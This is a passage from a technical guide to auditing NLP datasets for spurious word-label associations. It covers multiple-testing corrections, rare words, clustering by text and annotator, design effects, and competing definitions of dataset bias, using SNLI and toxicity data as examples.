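This is a large sacrifice to protect against a small error. For two decades, statisticians widely believed that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure kept the false discovery rate within the chosen level for two-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, whatever their correlations. Dobriban (2026) disproved this in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, using a counterexample found by the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro. In that counterexample, the rate provably exceeds 0.0104 at a level of 0.01 when the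 number of tests is large enough. Lei (2026) constructed worse cases in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* At a level of 0.01, the rate can reach at least 1.36 times the level for two-sided tests and 1.83 times for one-sided tests. An auditor who reviews every flagged word would hardly notice if 1.8% of them were false alarms instead of 1%.

The larger danger is that the share of false alarms in a single dataset can be far from the average. *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not* (Sun, 2026) analyses two-sided tests with weak correlations, where the procedure flags a substantial share of the results. With a typical correlation of 0.1, the average share of false alarms changes by about 1% of its usual value. But the standard deviation of the share across datasets is about 60% of that value, so at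 a level of 5%, one dataset might have 2% false alarms and another 8%. Most pairs of words share few examples, so the typical correlation in a large vocabulary is probably well below 0.1.

Strong correlations between features can lead the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to flag many of them falsely at once. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, simulated biological datasets with 10,000 features, none of which had any real effect. At a level of 5%, the procedure correctly flagged nothing in more than 95% of the datasets, but in the rest it sometimes flagged as many as 20% of the features. A comparable text dataset would be one built from templates. If 40 words occur only in one template, they have identical counts and p-values, so the procedure flags either all of them or none. If it flags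 them all, an auditor may treat them as 40 separate pieces of evidence, although together they provide only one.

### Shuffling the labels and keeping the extreme value

Westfall and Young developed a correction that estimates the dependence between tests from the data. The auditor shuffles the labels among the texts, as in the permutation test of the whole vocabulary. This does not change which words occur together. After each shuffle, the auditor recalculates the p-values for all words and labels and records only the smallest. The real labelling and 999 shuffles give 1,000 minimum p-values. At a level of 0.01, the auditor flags an association if its real p-value is lower than at least 990 of them. This limits the familywise error rate, as Bonferroni does. A stepwise version removes the flagged associations and repeats the comparison, much as in Holm's method.

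Statisticians usually describe the method in terms of the largest test statistic instead of the smallest p-value, but for words, exact p-values are safer than z-scores. If 1% of comments are toxic, a word that occurs only once, in a toxic comment, has a z-score of 9.9. In a vocabulary with thousands of words that occur once, almost every shuffle would produce such a score, and a common word would need a z-score above 9.9 to be listed. The rare word's exact p-value is 0.01, which is too large to affect the cut-off.

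The method flagged 74 of Hemerik's 4,088 genes, and Holm flagged 53. The gain from accounting for dependence between tests is likely to be smaller for words, unless the dataset contains many templates or near-copies. The shuffles should also follow the dataset's design. In SNLI, each caption received one hypothesis per label, so the auditor should shuffle labels only among the hypotheses for the same caption.

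The same shuffles can support a more lenient goal. *Resampling-based multi-resolution false discovery exceedance control* (Hemerik, 2026) presents a method that limits the share of false alarms, with a stated confidence, in the full list and in every shorter list taken from the top. If it flags 42 words with a limit of 5% and a confidence of 95%, the auditor can be 95% confident that there are no false alarms among the top 19 words and at most one among the top 39. This suits an auditor who reads from the top and stops when time runs out.

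### Rare words and minimum counts

A rare word can have only a few p-values, so exact tests are conservative for it. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure remains valid for these discrete p-values if the tests are independent, but it becomes stricter than necessary. Words that could never be significant still count towards m and lower the threshold for all the others.

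A minimum count solves this problem. If requiring ten occurrences reduces the vocabulary from 28,000 words to 10,000, the number of tests falls from 84,000 to 30,000, and the Bonferroni threshold becomes 2.8 times as high. Gardner and colleagues used a minimum of ten when they plotted pairs of verbs and prepositions. This filter is safe because it ignores the labels. If a word has no connection with the label, its total count doesn't help predict how its occurrences divide among the labels, so its p-value is as reliable as before.

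Filtering words by their labels before testing can invalidate the correction. Suppose that 1,000 words with no connection to the label occur five times each, and that an auditor keeps only those with a p(l|w) of at least 0.8 for contradiction. About 45 words will pass by chance, each with a p-value of 0.045 or less. Benjamini-Hochberg at a level of 0.05 would flag all 45 if the auditor applied it only to them, but none if the auditor applied it to all 1,000 words. Trying several minimum counts and keeping the one that yields the most significant words is a milder form of the same mistake.

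### Why the top words look stronger than they are

Words reach the top of a list partly through luck, so their measured associations are too strong on average. Suppose many words occur 100 times each, and each occurrence has a 50% chance of being in a contradiction, compared with a base rate of 1/3. At a z-score threshold of 5.17, a word needs at least 58 contradictions to make the list. Only about 7% of these words will have that many, and they will have almost 60 on average. They would appear to exceed the base rate by 26 percentage points, when the true figure is 17. The problem is negligible for a word like "nobody", which occurs thousands of times and is far above the threshold.

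To correct this, the auditor can randomly split the data into two halves before counting anything, keeping all hypotheses for the same caption in the same half. The auditor then chooses words in the discovery half, and measures and re-tests them in the confirmation half. Luck in the first half does not carry over to the second, so words like those in the example would average 50% there. In the confirmation half, the auditor only has to correct for the associations being re-tested. The automated system in *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) re-tests its candidates on held-out data in the same way.

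The auditor should report the confirmation figures for every re-tested word, because omitting those that fail would bring back some of the overestimation. A successful confirmation rules out luck but not a fault in data collection, because such a fault affects both halves equally.

Splitting also makes weak associations harder to find. Halving the data divides z-scores by about 1.4, so a word that would score 6 on the full dataset scores about 4.2. That score would miss the Bonferroni threshold but could still pass Benjamini-Hochberg, so Benjamini-Hochberg is a better choice for the discovery half.

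An alternative that uses all the data is to widen the confidence intervals. With 84,000 tests, intervals that extend 4.99 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96 have about a 95% chance of all being correct, so they remain valid for whichever words the auditor picks. For "is sleeping", this lowers the bottom of the interval for the odds ratio from 11.4 to 9.9. For rare words, the intervals often become too wide to be useful.

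### Choosing a correction

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 words that each occur 500 times and have a true p(l|w) of 0.42, against a base rate of 1/3. Bonferroni, with a z-score threshold of 5.17, would find about 160 of them. Benjamini-Hochberg, with the cut-off of 3.29 from the earlier example, would find about 780. Each missed word occurs in about 43 more examples with one label than expected from the base rate, and a classifier can learn from many such words together.

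Kanduri and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations where 1–2% of the features had real effects. Bonferroni and Holm produced the fewest false positives but found the fewest real effects. Benjamini-Hochberg found the most real effects but sometimes produced many false positives, and Benjamini-Yekutieli came in between. The researchers deliberately included about 60 datasets on which Benjamini-Hochberg had previously done badly, so the comparison exaggerates how often it fails.

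In most audits, a person reviews the flagged words, and a false alarm takes about a minute to check. At a false discovery rate of 10%, a list of 2,000 associations would contain about 200 false alarms, which would take a little over three hours to check. A missed artifact stays in the dataset and may inflate the score of every model tested on it. Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% or 10%, with a minimum count and a confirmation half, is therefore a sensible default. Benjamini and Yekutieli also recommend limiting the false discovery rate when the results are candidates for further study, and accept levels higher than the usual 0.05.

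A stricter method is better when an audit makes a public claim about one particular word, or when nobody will check the results, for example if a program deletes every example that contains a flagged word. Holm's method is enough if the words rarely occur together. If the dataset contains many templates or near-copies, shuffling the labels is worth the extra computing time, as long as the shuffles keep related examples together.

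## How sample size and repeated sources change the findings

Whichever correction an auditor chooses, a word's result depends on how often it occurs and where those occurrences come from. A rare word cannot pass the threshold even if it appears only in texts with the same label, while a very common word can pass even if its association with a label is too weak to matter. The tests also treat every occurrence as independent evidence, although many may come from a single text or one prolific annotator.

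### Words too rare to test

Gardner and colleagues set their Bonferroni threshold for SNLI at about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. A word that occurs n times, always under the same label, has an exact p-value of (1/3)ⁿ, which is 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ for 13 occurrences and 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ for 14. A word therefore needs at least 14 occurrences to be significant. With the Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off of 0.0005 from the earlier example, seven can be enough.

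The minimum number of occurrences also depends on how common the label is. If 1% of comments are toxic, a word that appears only in toxic comments needs four occurrences to pass the Bonferroni threshold. A word that appears only in harmless comments needs almost 1,500, because even a hundred harmless comments in a row would be unsurprising.

These minimums can exclude most of a vocabulary. *Toward more careful corpus statistics* (Gries, 2022) uses a million words of British English in which about 58% of the different word forms occur only once.

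Words that occur more often than the minimum may still have little chance of being detected. Suppose each occurrence of a word has a true probability of 0.5 of being in a contradiction, well above the base rate of 1/3. At the Bonferroni threshold, the exact binomial test has about a 0.07% chance of detecting this association if the word occurs 30 times, 4% if it occurs 100 times and 80% if it occurs 300 times. The table uses the z-test to show how strong an association must be at higher counts.

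| Occurrences | Smallest significant share under one label | True share that gives 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.567 | 0.608 |
| 1,000 | 0.407 | 0.420 |
| 10,000 | 0.357 | 0.361 |
| 100,000 | 0.341 | 0.342 |

At 100 occurrences, the exact test is slightly stricter and requires a share of 0.59.

A word that misses the threshold may still be associated with a label. If five of a word's 14 occurrences are in contradictions, the observed share is close to the base rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.61. The audit should report how many words were too rare to reach significance, so that readers do not take their absence from the list as evidence of no association.

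### Slight associations in large datasets

In the rejection-sampling model behind the z-test, a person discards a share r of the negative reviews that contain a certain word. With two equally common labels, the share of positive reviews among those with the word then exceeds 0.5 by r/(2(2 − r)). Dividing this by the standard error, 0.5/√n, gives the expected z-score:

z = r√n/(2 − r).

At a rejection rate of r = 0.05, 51.3% of the reviews with the word are positive, and the expected z-score passes the Bonferroni threshold of 4.96 at about 37,000 occurrences. It passes at about 220 occurrences when r = 0.5 and at about 970,000 when r = 0.01. Any fixed collection bias, however small, will become statistically significant with enough occurrences.

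Gardner and colleagues found far fewer significant words in a random sample of 24% of SNLI's training data than in the full set. Sampling at this rate roughly halves every z-score, so a word needs a score of about 10 in the full set to keep a score of 5 in the sample. They conclude that larger datasets are more likely to have artifacts, but in their own model, more data only makes weaker associations detectable and doesn't change the strength of any association. Comparing two datasets by their number of significant words is therefore fair only if the auditor first cuts them to the same size.

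Kilgarriff (2005) takes the argument further in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, arguing that people choose words for a purpose, so no two features of language are completely unrelated and the null hypothesis is always false. In his supermarket example, a thousand shopping trips would show that people who buy strawberries tend to buy cream. With a billion trips, even cat food and shoe polish would probably be associated, perhaps because both sell slightly better on Saturdays. A significant result would then show only that the sample was large enough to detect an association.

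Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics*, disputes part of this, arguing that a test assumes only that the researcher sampled at random from some population, not that people choose words at random. Koplenig agrees that large samples make small differences significant, and says that a difference between 50.05% and 50.00% becomes significant at the 0.01 level with roughly 600,000 cases. However, that sample size fits a difference between 50.5% and 50.0%, and the smaller difference would take about 60 million cases.

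Koplenig wants linguists to give up significance tests altogether, because no collection of texts is a random sample of a language. This objection has less force in an audit, which usually concerns one dataset and the procedure that produced it. An auditor who wants to know only what the dataset contains can count. A test is relevant when the auditor wants to know whether the same procedure would produce an association between a word and a label again.

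### Testing against a minimum effect

In reply to Kilgarriff, Gries (2010) argues in *Help in Applying Appropriate Statistical Test and Its Interpretation* that p-values sometimes work exactly as they should once researchers correct them for multiple tests. But a correction only postpones the problem. If the z-score threshold rises from 2.33 to 4.96, a slight association still becomes significant with about 4.5 times as many occurrences. According to Koplenig, Gries had also proposed in 2005 that researchers take effect size into account, which is a better answer.

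One way to do so is to change the null hypothesis. Instead of testing whether p(l|w) exceeds the base rate p0, the auditor tests whether it exceeds p0 + δ, where δ is the smallest difference that would matter:

z = (p̂ − p0 − δ)/√((p0 + δ)(1 − p0 − δ)/n).

With δ = 0.05 in SNLI, a word can be significant only if more than 38.3% of its occurrences are in one class, no matter how often it occurs. The phrase "in the" remains significant, with 42% of its 33,127 occurrences in contradictions, although its z-score drops from 33.5 to 13.7. "Man is" has a share of 36%, so more data would not make it significant unless that share rose.

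The auditor should choose δ before seeing the results and give a reason for the choice. One proposal, in the message Gries was answering, is to ignore any word whose frequency differs between two kinds of text by less than a factor of two. This rule would exclude "in the", although it occurs in almost 3,000 more contradictions than expected. An auditor looking for the words that skew the most examples should therefore set a minimum number of surplus examples instead.

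A confidence interval serves the same purpose. For the share of "man is" occurrences that appear in contradictions, the interval runs from 0.356 to 0.364, so the association is almost certainly real but small. However, the interval, like the test, assumes that occurrences are independent, which is often untrue in real texts.

### Repetition within a text

A text that uses a word once is likely to use it again. Church, in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, measured this in Associated Press news stories. In 1990, about 1.5% of the stories had the word "hostages" in their second half, compared with 56% of the stories that had it in their first half. The name of the Panamanian ruler Noriega appeared in about 0.6% of stories, but a story that mentioned him once had roughly a 75% chance of mentioning him again.

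The tendency is strongest for words that carry the topic. "Kennedy" and "except" were about equally common, but a story with "Kennedy" in its first half had a 27–40% chance of containing it in the second, compared with about 5% for "except". Many words that interest auditors, such as insults and group names, also carry the topic, so tests that count occurrences probably overstate the evidence for them more than for words like "except".

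*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives an extreme case from 409 works of fiction by male and female authors. The name "Matilda" occurs 408 times in the men's texts and 169 times in the women's, and is almost three times as frequent in the men's. The chi-squared test gives a p-value below 0.0001, but all 408 occurrences are in one book. Counting texts instead of occurrences reverses the association, because the name appears in one text by a man and four by women.

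### Annotators and near-copies

Counting each example once removes the effect of repetition within a text, but examples can also share a source. Crowd workers usually write many examples each, and their habits differ. For *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) obtained the annotators' identities for three datasets. MultiNLI had 380 annotators for about 400,000 examples. OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, had 84 annotators for 5,457 examples, and one person had written 24% of the examples.

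Geva and colleagues trained BERT to recognise the five most productive annotators of each dataset from their writing. It did well on OpenBookQA's top annotator and on CommonsenseQA, another set of multiple-choice questions, but poorly on MultiNLI. They then tested the model on examples by annotators absent from its training data. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size for all five groups of annotators tested. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell in only about half of the cases.

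Geva and colleagues tested whether some annotators simply wrote harder questions by moving 10–30% of a productive annotator's examples into the training set. Accuracy on that annotator's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on the two question-answering datasets, so unfamiliarity with the annotator's habits explained much of the difficulty there. Accuracy barely changed on MultiNLI. These results come from a 2019 model, and stronger models may depend less on an annotator's habits, but the habits affect the word counts whichever model is used.

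Adding annotators helps only with habits that differ from person to person. Gardner and colleagues explain that these tend to cancel out when a dataset combines many people's work, but shared habits remain. If the instructions lead all workers to write "outdoors", hiring ten times as many will not weaken the word's association with the label. A dataset whose hypotheses all come from one language model has, in effect, a single annotator, and no test on that dataset can show whether another model would produce the same patterns.

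Templates and near-copies are a more severe form of the same problem. Suppose a collection contains 14 lightly edited copies of one contradiction. Any word that occurs in all 14 and nowhere else reaches the Bonferroni threshold for SNLI, although all the evidence comes from a single sentence. The auditor should remove near-copies before counting, or count them as one example.

### The design effect

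Survey researchers have long had to deal with this problem, since they often interview several people in the same village or household. The design effect, a term that the statistician Leslie Kish coined in 1965, is the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling method divided by its variance under simple random sampling with the same sample size, as the UN Statistics Division explains in a handbook chapter. For clusters of equal size, PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect*, a tutorial on sampling from several sites, gives the formula

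design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between observations from the same cluster. The effective sample size is the actual size divided by the design effect, and z-scores shrink by the square root of the design effect.

Suppose that a word occurs in 1,000 hypotheses, 50 from each of 20 annotators, and that ρ, the correlation between the labels of two such hypotheses from the same annotator, is 0.1. If the average share of contradictions is 1/3, this value means that individual annotators' shares typically differ from the average by about 15 percentage points. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9, so the 1,000 hypotheses carry about as much information as 170 independent ones, and z-scores are about 2.4 times too high. If 41% of the hypotheses with the word are contradictions, the ordinary z-score is 5.1, which passes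 the Bonferroni threshold. The adjusted score is 2.1, which would not be significant at the 0.01 level even for a single test.

Collecting more hypotheses from the same annotators hardly helps. With 20 annotators and a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20/0.1, or 200, no matter how many hypotheses containing the word they write.

The design effect is even larger when annotators contribute unequal numbers of examples, because m is then the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of examples. If one annotator wrote 240 of the 1,000 hypotheses and the other 19 wrote 40 each, m is 88 and the design effect is 9.7.

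### What happens when texts are divided at random

Dividing texts at random is a good way to check a test, because any difference between the groups is then due to chance. Kilgarriff randomly divided 820 long texts from the British National Corpus, a collection of British English, into two halves. For each word, he calculated a term of the chi-squared statistic that should average 0.5. It averaged 18.76 for the ten most frequent words and 1.15 for the rarest group. Both halves came from the same collection, so the null hypothesis was true by design, and the high averages show that words cluster within texts. For the most frequent words, the result corresponds to a design effect of almost 40. Kilgarriff instead presents the results as evidence that the null hypothesis is always false.

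Lijffijt and colleagues repeated such a division 500 times, with 200 fiction texts on each side, and applied six tests to 3,302 words. If a test is sound, about 1% of a word's p-values should fall below 0.01, 10% below 0.1 and so on. They counted the words whose p-values clearly departed from this pattern.

| Test | Words with unsound p-values | Unit the test treats as independent |
|---|---|---|
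| Log-likelihood ratio | 65% | word |
| Pearson's chi-squared | 57.6% | word |
| Inter-arrival time | 16.3% | gap between occurrences |
| t-test, Wilcoxon rank-sum and bootstrap | 3.6–4.8% | text |

These percentages show the share of words for which each test gives p-values that are too low, not the tests' false alarm rates. When Lijffijt and colleagues shuffled individual words between the two sides instead of whole texts, the chi-squared test's p-values were no longer too low for any word, and the log-likelihood ratio test's were too low for only 3.9%. Most of the failures therefore occur because words cluster within texts.

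When Lijffijt and colleagues compared books by male and female authors, the chi-squared test flagged at least 53 very common words that the bootstrap did not. These included "back", "down", "out" and "up", all more frequent in the men's books. The researchers remark that someone could easily mistake this for a discovery about men's interest in space and direction.

Correcting for multiple tests does not solve the problem. In *Inadequacy of the chi-squared test to examine vocabulary differences between corpora*, Bestgen examined a method that Oakes and Farrow had used to find the typical words of five national varieties of English. The method combined a Bonferroni threshold of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ with a rule that excluded words concentrated in a small part of a corpus. One reason for the rule was that the chi-squared test had ranked "thalidomide" among the most typical words of British English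 because one text used it 55 times.

Bestgen shuffled the texts among the five varieties 10,000 times. About ten shuffles should have produced false alarms, but all 10,000 did, with an average of 170 words each, or 577 without the rule about concentrated words. The real data gave 1,050 significant words, so chance could account for about 16% of them. A rule strict enough to cut the share of shuffles with false alarms to 35% would have left only 27 words in the real data, mostly ones like "and" and "the". Raising the significance threshold instead would have removed "color" and "center" from the American English list. Changing the unit of analysis is better than continuing to tighten the threshold.

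### Shuffling and resampling whole sources

If all texts from a source have the same label, the auditor can run a permutation test on a word by shuffling the labels among whole sources instead of individual texts.

The number of sources then limits the p-value. Ten harmful and ten harmless sources allow 184,756 arrangements, so the p-value cannot fall below 5.4 × 10⁻⁶. No word could reach the Bonferroni threshold of 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, even if each source contributed a million texts. Computing time can also be a problem. Bestgen calculates that Oakes and Farrow's strict threshold would require more than 500 million shuffles. Westfall and Young's method needs only about a thousand.

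This test does not suit annotators, because they usually write examples under every label. Shuffling the labels within each annotator's examples would not solve the problem either. If one person writes "nobody" in hundreds of contradictions, the shuffles will correctly show that the association in the dataset is not due to chance, but they will not show whether other annotators share the habit.

An auditor can use a bootstrap by source to test whether other annotators from the same pool would produce the same association between a word and a label. If a dataset has 20 annotators, the auditor draws 20 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor includes all of an annotator's examples each time that annotator is drawn, calculates the difference between p(l|w) and the base rate of l, and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The middle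 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the data do not show that other annotators would produce the association.

The choice of resampling unit can change the result. Gries compared the frequencies of "give" (444 occurrences) and "given" (365) in the million-word corpus. When he resampled individual words, the intervals were 405–484 and 327–401, which do not overlap. When he resampled whole texts, the intervals overlapped considerably.

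Rare words remain difficult for all of these methods. Lijffijt and colleagues found that for words occurring between 20 and 50 times, the t-test and the Wilcoxon test gave unsound p-values in nearly half of cases, and the bootstrap by text did best.

### Conversations

Research on language models often labels each turn of a conversation separately, for example as manipulative or not. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) tested whether 66 numerical measures of turns were associated with three labels, using 11,639 pairs of turns from 202 conversations between people and language models. When he treated all turns as independent and applied a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 65 of 113 tests were significant. When he resampled whole conversations and adjusted for the similarity of neighbouring turns, 35 remained significant at the ordinary threshold, a loss of 46%, and 30 remained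 significant after a correction for multiple tests.

The adjustment depends on how strongly each series persists from one turn to the next. If ρx is the correlation between neighbouring values of the measure and ρy the same for the label, n turns are worth about

n(1 − ρxρy)/(1 + ρxρy)

independent ones. In Schessl's example, 200 turns with correlations of 0.8 and 0.33 are worth about 116, and a p-value of 0.034 becomes 0.11. Because the formula uses the product, persistence does little harm unless both the measure and the label have it. In simulations without any real association, the ordinary test stayed close to its intended false alarm rate when either series was independent. When both persisted, it raised a false alarm in up to 71% of cases.

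A word can keep appearing across turns in the same way, particularly if it belongs to the topic. By contrast, the three hypotheses for an SNLI caption often share words but have different labels, so the proportion of each label among examples containing a given word varies less than an ordinary test assumes.

The size of the problem depends on the dataset. In three public collections of dialogue, Schessl found that the adjustment removed at most 5.3% of the significant associations. In a collection of counselling sessions, resampling whole recordings instead of single utterances made the typical confidence interval 1.7 times as wide, a design effect of about 3. His own conversations came from only four users, one of whom contributed 79% of the turns, so the loss of 46% may not be typical. Resampling users would also be unreliable there, because the method tends to flag too many associations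 when clusters are few or very unequal in size.

### When the sources are unknown

Many public datasets do not say who wrote each example. Geva and colleagues had to get this information for MultiNLI and CommonsenseQA from researchers involved in making them. An auditor who cannot get it can calculate how large a design effect would make each association non-significant, by dividing its z-score by the threshold and squaring the result. For "nobody" in SNLI, with a z-score of 68.4 and a threshold of 4.96, that design effect is about 190, so the association would remain significant even with a great deal of clustering. For "man is", with a z-score of 13.5, it is 7.4, only slightly more than the 5.9 in the example with 20 annotators.

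## Deciding whether an association is a bias

A word flagged by every statistical test can still be a good reason to predict the label. "Nobody" predicts the contradiction label in SNLI, "amazing" predicts the positive label in film reviews, and "gay" predicts the toxic label in the Wikipedia comment data. Tests would flag all three, but researchers disagree about which of them are biases.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) identifies three definitions of a "spurious" association that researchers use. The first is an association with no apparent reason behind it, the second is one that fails in new contexts, and the third is any association between a single word and a label. The first definition is subjective, since some people would call "not" a genuine sign of contradiction. The second could cover even the association between "amazing" and positive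 reviews, which fails when a review is sarcastic.

### The view that every single-word association is spurious

Gardner and colleagues defend the broadest definition. They call a task a competency problem if p(l|w), the probability of label l given word w, is the same for every label, whatever the word. They argue that the meaning of a sentence comes from how its words combine, so one word reveals little about the whole. A competent speaker knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and would not judge a review by that word alone. Reviewers do mostly use "amazing" as praise, but a model that learns this has learned about reviewers' habits rather than about how language works.

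Gardner and colleagues accept that a model that relies on associations between single words and labels can be useful. For sorting film reviews accurately, it makes sense to use "amazing". But if the goal is to test whether a machine understands how people express opinions, the word must not predict the label, because otherwise the machine could pass without combining any words. The same association can therefore be harmless in one dataset and a bias in another. Usefulness is not a safe standard for identity terms, however, because a useful predictor can still be a bias, as "gay" was for toxicity in the Wikipedia data.

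They do not count as artifacts a few verb-preposition pairs in their grammar task that each almost always had the same answer. A phrase beginning with "of", for example, attaches to the verb "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic sentences, so the rules of English nearly fix the label. "Nobody" predicts contradiction in SNLI about as reliably, but because of what the workers chose to write. The auditor cannot use p(l|w) to distinguish these cases and has to know why the share is so high.

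Schwartz and Stanovsky object that the argument also applies to combinations of words. Suppose a training set consists of "very good" and "not bad", labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good", labelled negative. Each of the four words appears once under each label, so the set meets the competency definition. A model could still memorise the pairs and then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Context can change the meaning of a pair as well as a word, so pairs should count as spurious too, and then longer phrases. If no combination of words predicted the label, a model would have nothing to learn. Gardner and colleagues concede that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary.

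### Predicting the label and changing it

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, asks instead whether changing the word would change the label. In his toy language, each sentence names a dish, followed by a verb that may be negated and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective.

Let the four combinations of dish and sentiment have these probabilities:

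| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

The share of positive sentences among those about pizza is (1 + α)/2. If α is 0.6, the share is 80%, and 100 such sentences would give a z-score of 6. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment, so a correct classifier would make the same prediction for both. Eisenstein says that the label is invariant to the dish, although the dish is informative about the label.

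A word can also affect the label without being associated with it. Suppose that half the positive sentences say "was delicious" and half say "wasn't disappointing", while half the negative ones say "was disappointing" and half say "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" and "wasn't" each appear equally often under both labels, so no test would flag them, even though replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" or "wasn't" with "was" reverses the sentiment.

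This perfect balance is very unlikely in real text. If writers use negation in 5% of positive sentences and 15% of negative ones, 86% of the sentences with a favourable adjective are positive, compared with 25% of those with a negation, even if nothing went wrong in the data collection. Eisenstein concludes that almost every word will be associated with some label, and that auditors should concentrate on words that predict the label without affecting it. Such associations are fragile because they depend on who wrote the reviews. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, for example, but they would probably still use "amazing" as praise.

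By this standard, the association between "amazing" and its label is legitimate, because replacing the word with "dull" can change the label. For "gay", the answer depends on which replacements the auditor allows. "I am a gay man" stays harmless if "tall" replaces "gay", and a sentence expressing hatred of gay people stays toxic if it names another group, but not if it names something other than people, such as a day of the week. The sensible comparison is with other groups, which makes the association between "gay" and the toxic label a bias.

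The word "nobody", SNLI's best-known artifact, is a difficult case because the label is not invariant to it. Changing "Nobody is outdoors" to "Somebody is outdoors" can turn a contradiction into an entailment. Eisenstein acknowledges this difficulty. In his toy language, neither standard gives a reason to treat negation differently from the adjective.

### Necessary words and sufficient words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, deal with negation by asking two questions instead of one. For a word w and a label l, they define two probabilities:

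- The probability of necessity (PN) concerns examples that contain w and carry l. It is the probability that the label would change if another word that fits the sentence replaced w.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns examples that lack w and carry another label. It is the probability that putting w into the text would change the label to l.

"Spielberg" in a film review has a low probability of necessity (PN) and a low probability of sufficiency (PS), since the director's name doesn't decide whether the review is favourable. "Not" in an inference task has a high PN and a low PS. A model needs the word to get the label right but must not rely on it alone. Joshi and colleagues therefore reject Gardner and colleagues' claim that any reliance on a single word is undesirable. They consider relying on "not" a fault only if the model ignores the other words that matter.

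To estimate PN, they had a language model replace the feature in 20 randomly chosen examples and then relabelled the results themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for a feature based on words shared by premise and hypothesis, and 0 for a pair of exclamation marks that they had added mostly to neutral hypotheses. If each figure comes from 20 examples, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.56 to 0.94 for negation and 0 to 0.17 for the exclamation marks, which is precise enough to separate those two features but not to rank features that are closer together.

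The two features affected training differently. Joshi and colleagues balanced the labels, then trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, only on examples with a feature and tested it on examples without it, or the reverse. Accuracy hardly depended on the exclamation marks. But a model trained on pairs with many shared words did badly on pairs with few, even though shared words had not predicted the label in training. Erasing information about shared words from the model's internal representation also lowered its accuracy, while erasing information about exclamation marks did little harm.

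"Nobody" probably has a high PN in SNLI, and its PS is probably high too, because nearly every caption describes somebody doing something. But if the premise were "The street is empty", "Nobody is in the street" would be an entailment. SNLI has too few such premises, so a model can correctly label hypotheses containing "nobody" without reading the premise. Replacing "amazing" may reverse the label of a one-sentence review, but in a long review the other sentences usually determine the label. An identity term scores low on both measures in most comments, so it belongs in the same category as "Spielberg".

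### Sorting words in practice

Estimating PN and PS for thousands of words would take far too much relabelling, so auditors usually rely on their own judgement. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, had two people judge words with large weights in a bag-of-words classifier. They counted a word as genuine if, all else being equal, they would expect it to help determine the label. They agreed on about 96% of the words and disagreed mostly about slang and abbreviations. They judged about a third of the words spurious in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments, but 54% in Kindle book reviews and 62% in tweets. Two people can agree about a word and both be wrong, because a word on a list has no context. For example, "joke" is praise in a sentence about someone's funny jokes but an insult in "This movie is a joke".

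Wang and Culotta then tried to automate the judgement. For each sentence containing a word, their program removes the word, keeps up to five words on either side, and uses BERT to find the most similar context in a sentence without the word. It then compares the two labels. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive review sentence, and its closest match, "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. This suggests that "refreshing" matters. "Under the direction of Spielberg" matched "under the direction of Kevin", and both sentences were positive. With labels of 1 and −1, the average difference over the N sentences containing the word estimates its effect:

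τ = (1/N) Σ (label of the sentence − label of its match).

The matches are often poor. Even in the "refreshing" example, the label of each sentence may depend on what follows "a movie that". Wang and Culotta therefore combined τ with other measures, including how similar the matches were, and trained a second classifier on the hand-judged words to separate spurious words from genuine ones.

| Dataset | AUROC, trained on the same dataset | AUROC, trained on the other dataset for the task |
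|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Tweets | 0.686 | 0.744 |

Scores like these are good enough to decide which words to read first, but not to delete words automatically.

When Wang and Culotta removed the words that the program considered spurious from the sentiment classifiers, performance rose by up to 20–30% on sentences where those words pointed to the wrong label and fell by about 20% on sentences where they pointed to the right one. The latter were more common, so overall performance declined. An auditor therefore cannot rule out bias by showing that a word improves accuracy on an ordinary test set.

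Another approach is to check whether the association also appears in data collected differently. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words correlate with contradiction in crowdsourced inference data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. This is good evidence that the strength of the "nobody" association comes from the writing task. By contrast, "amazing" would presumably indicate praise in any collection of reviews.

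The two datasets should draw on the same kind of text, or differences between the sources will distort the comparison. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, used PMI to compare two sets of tweets. In one, which was close to a random sample, the ten words most associated with abuse were all insults, slurs or swear words. In the other, collected by searching for particular topics, the top ten included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport".

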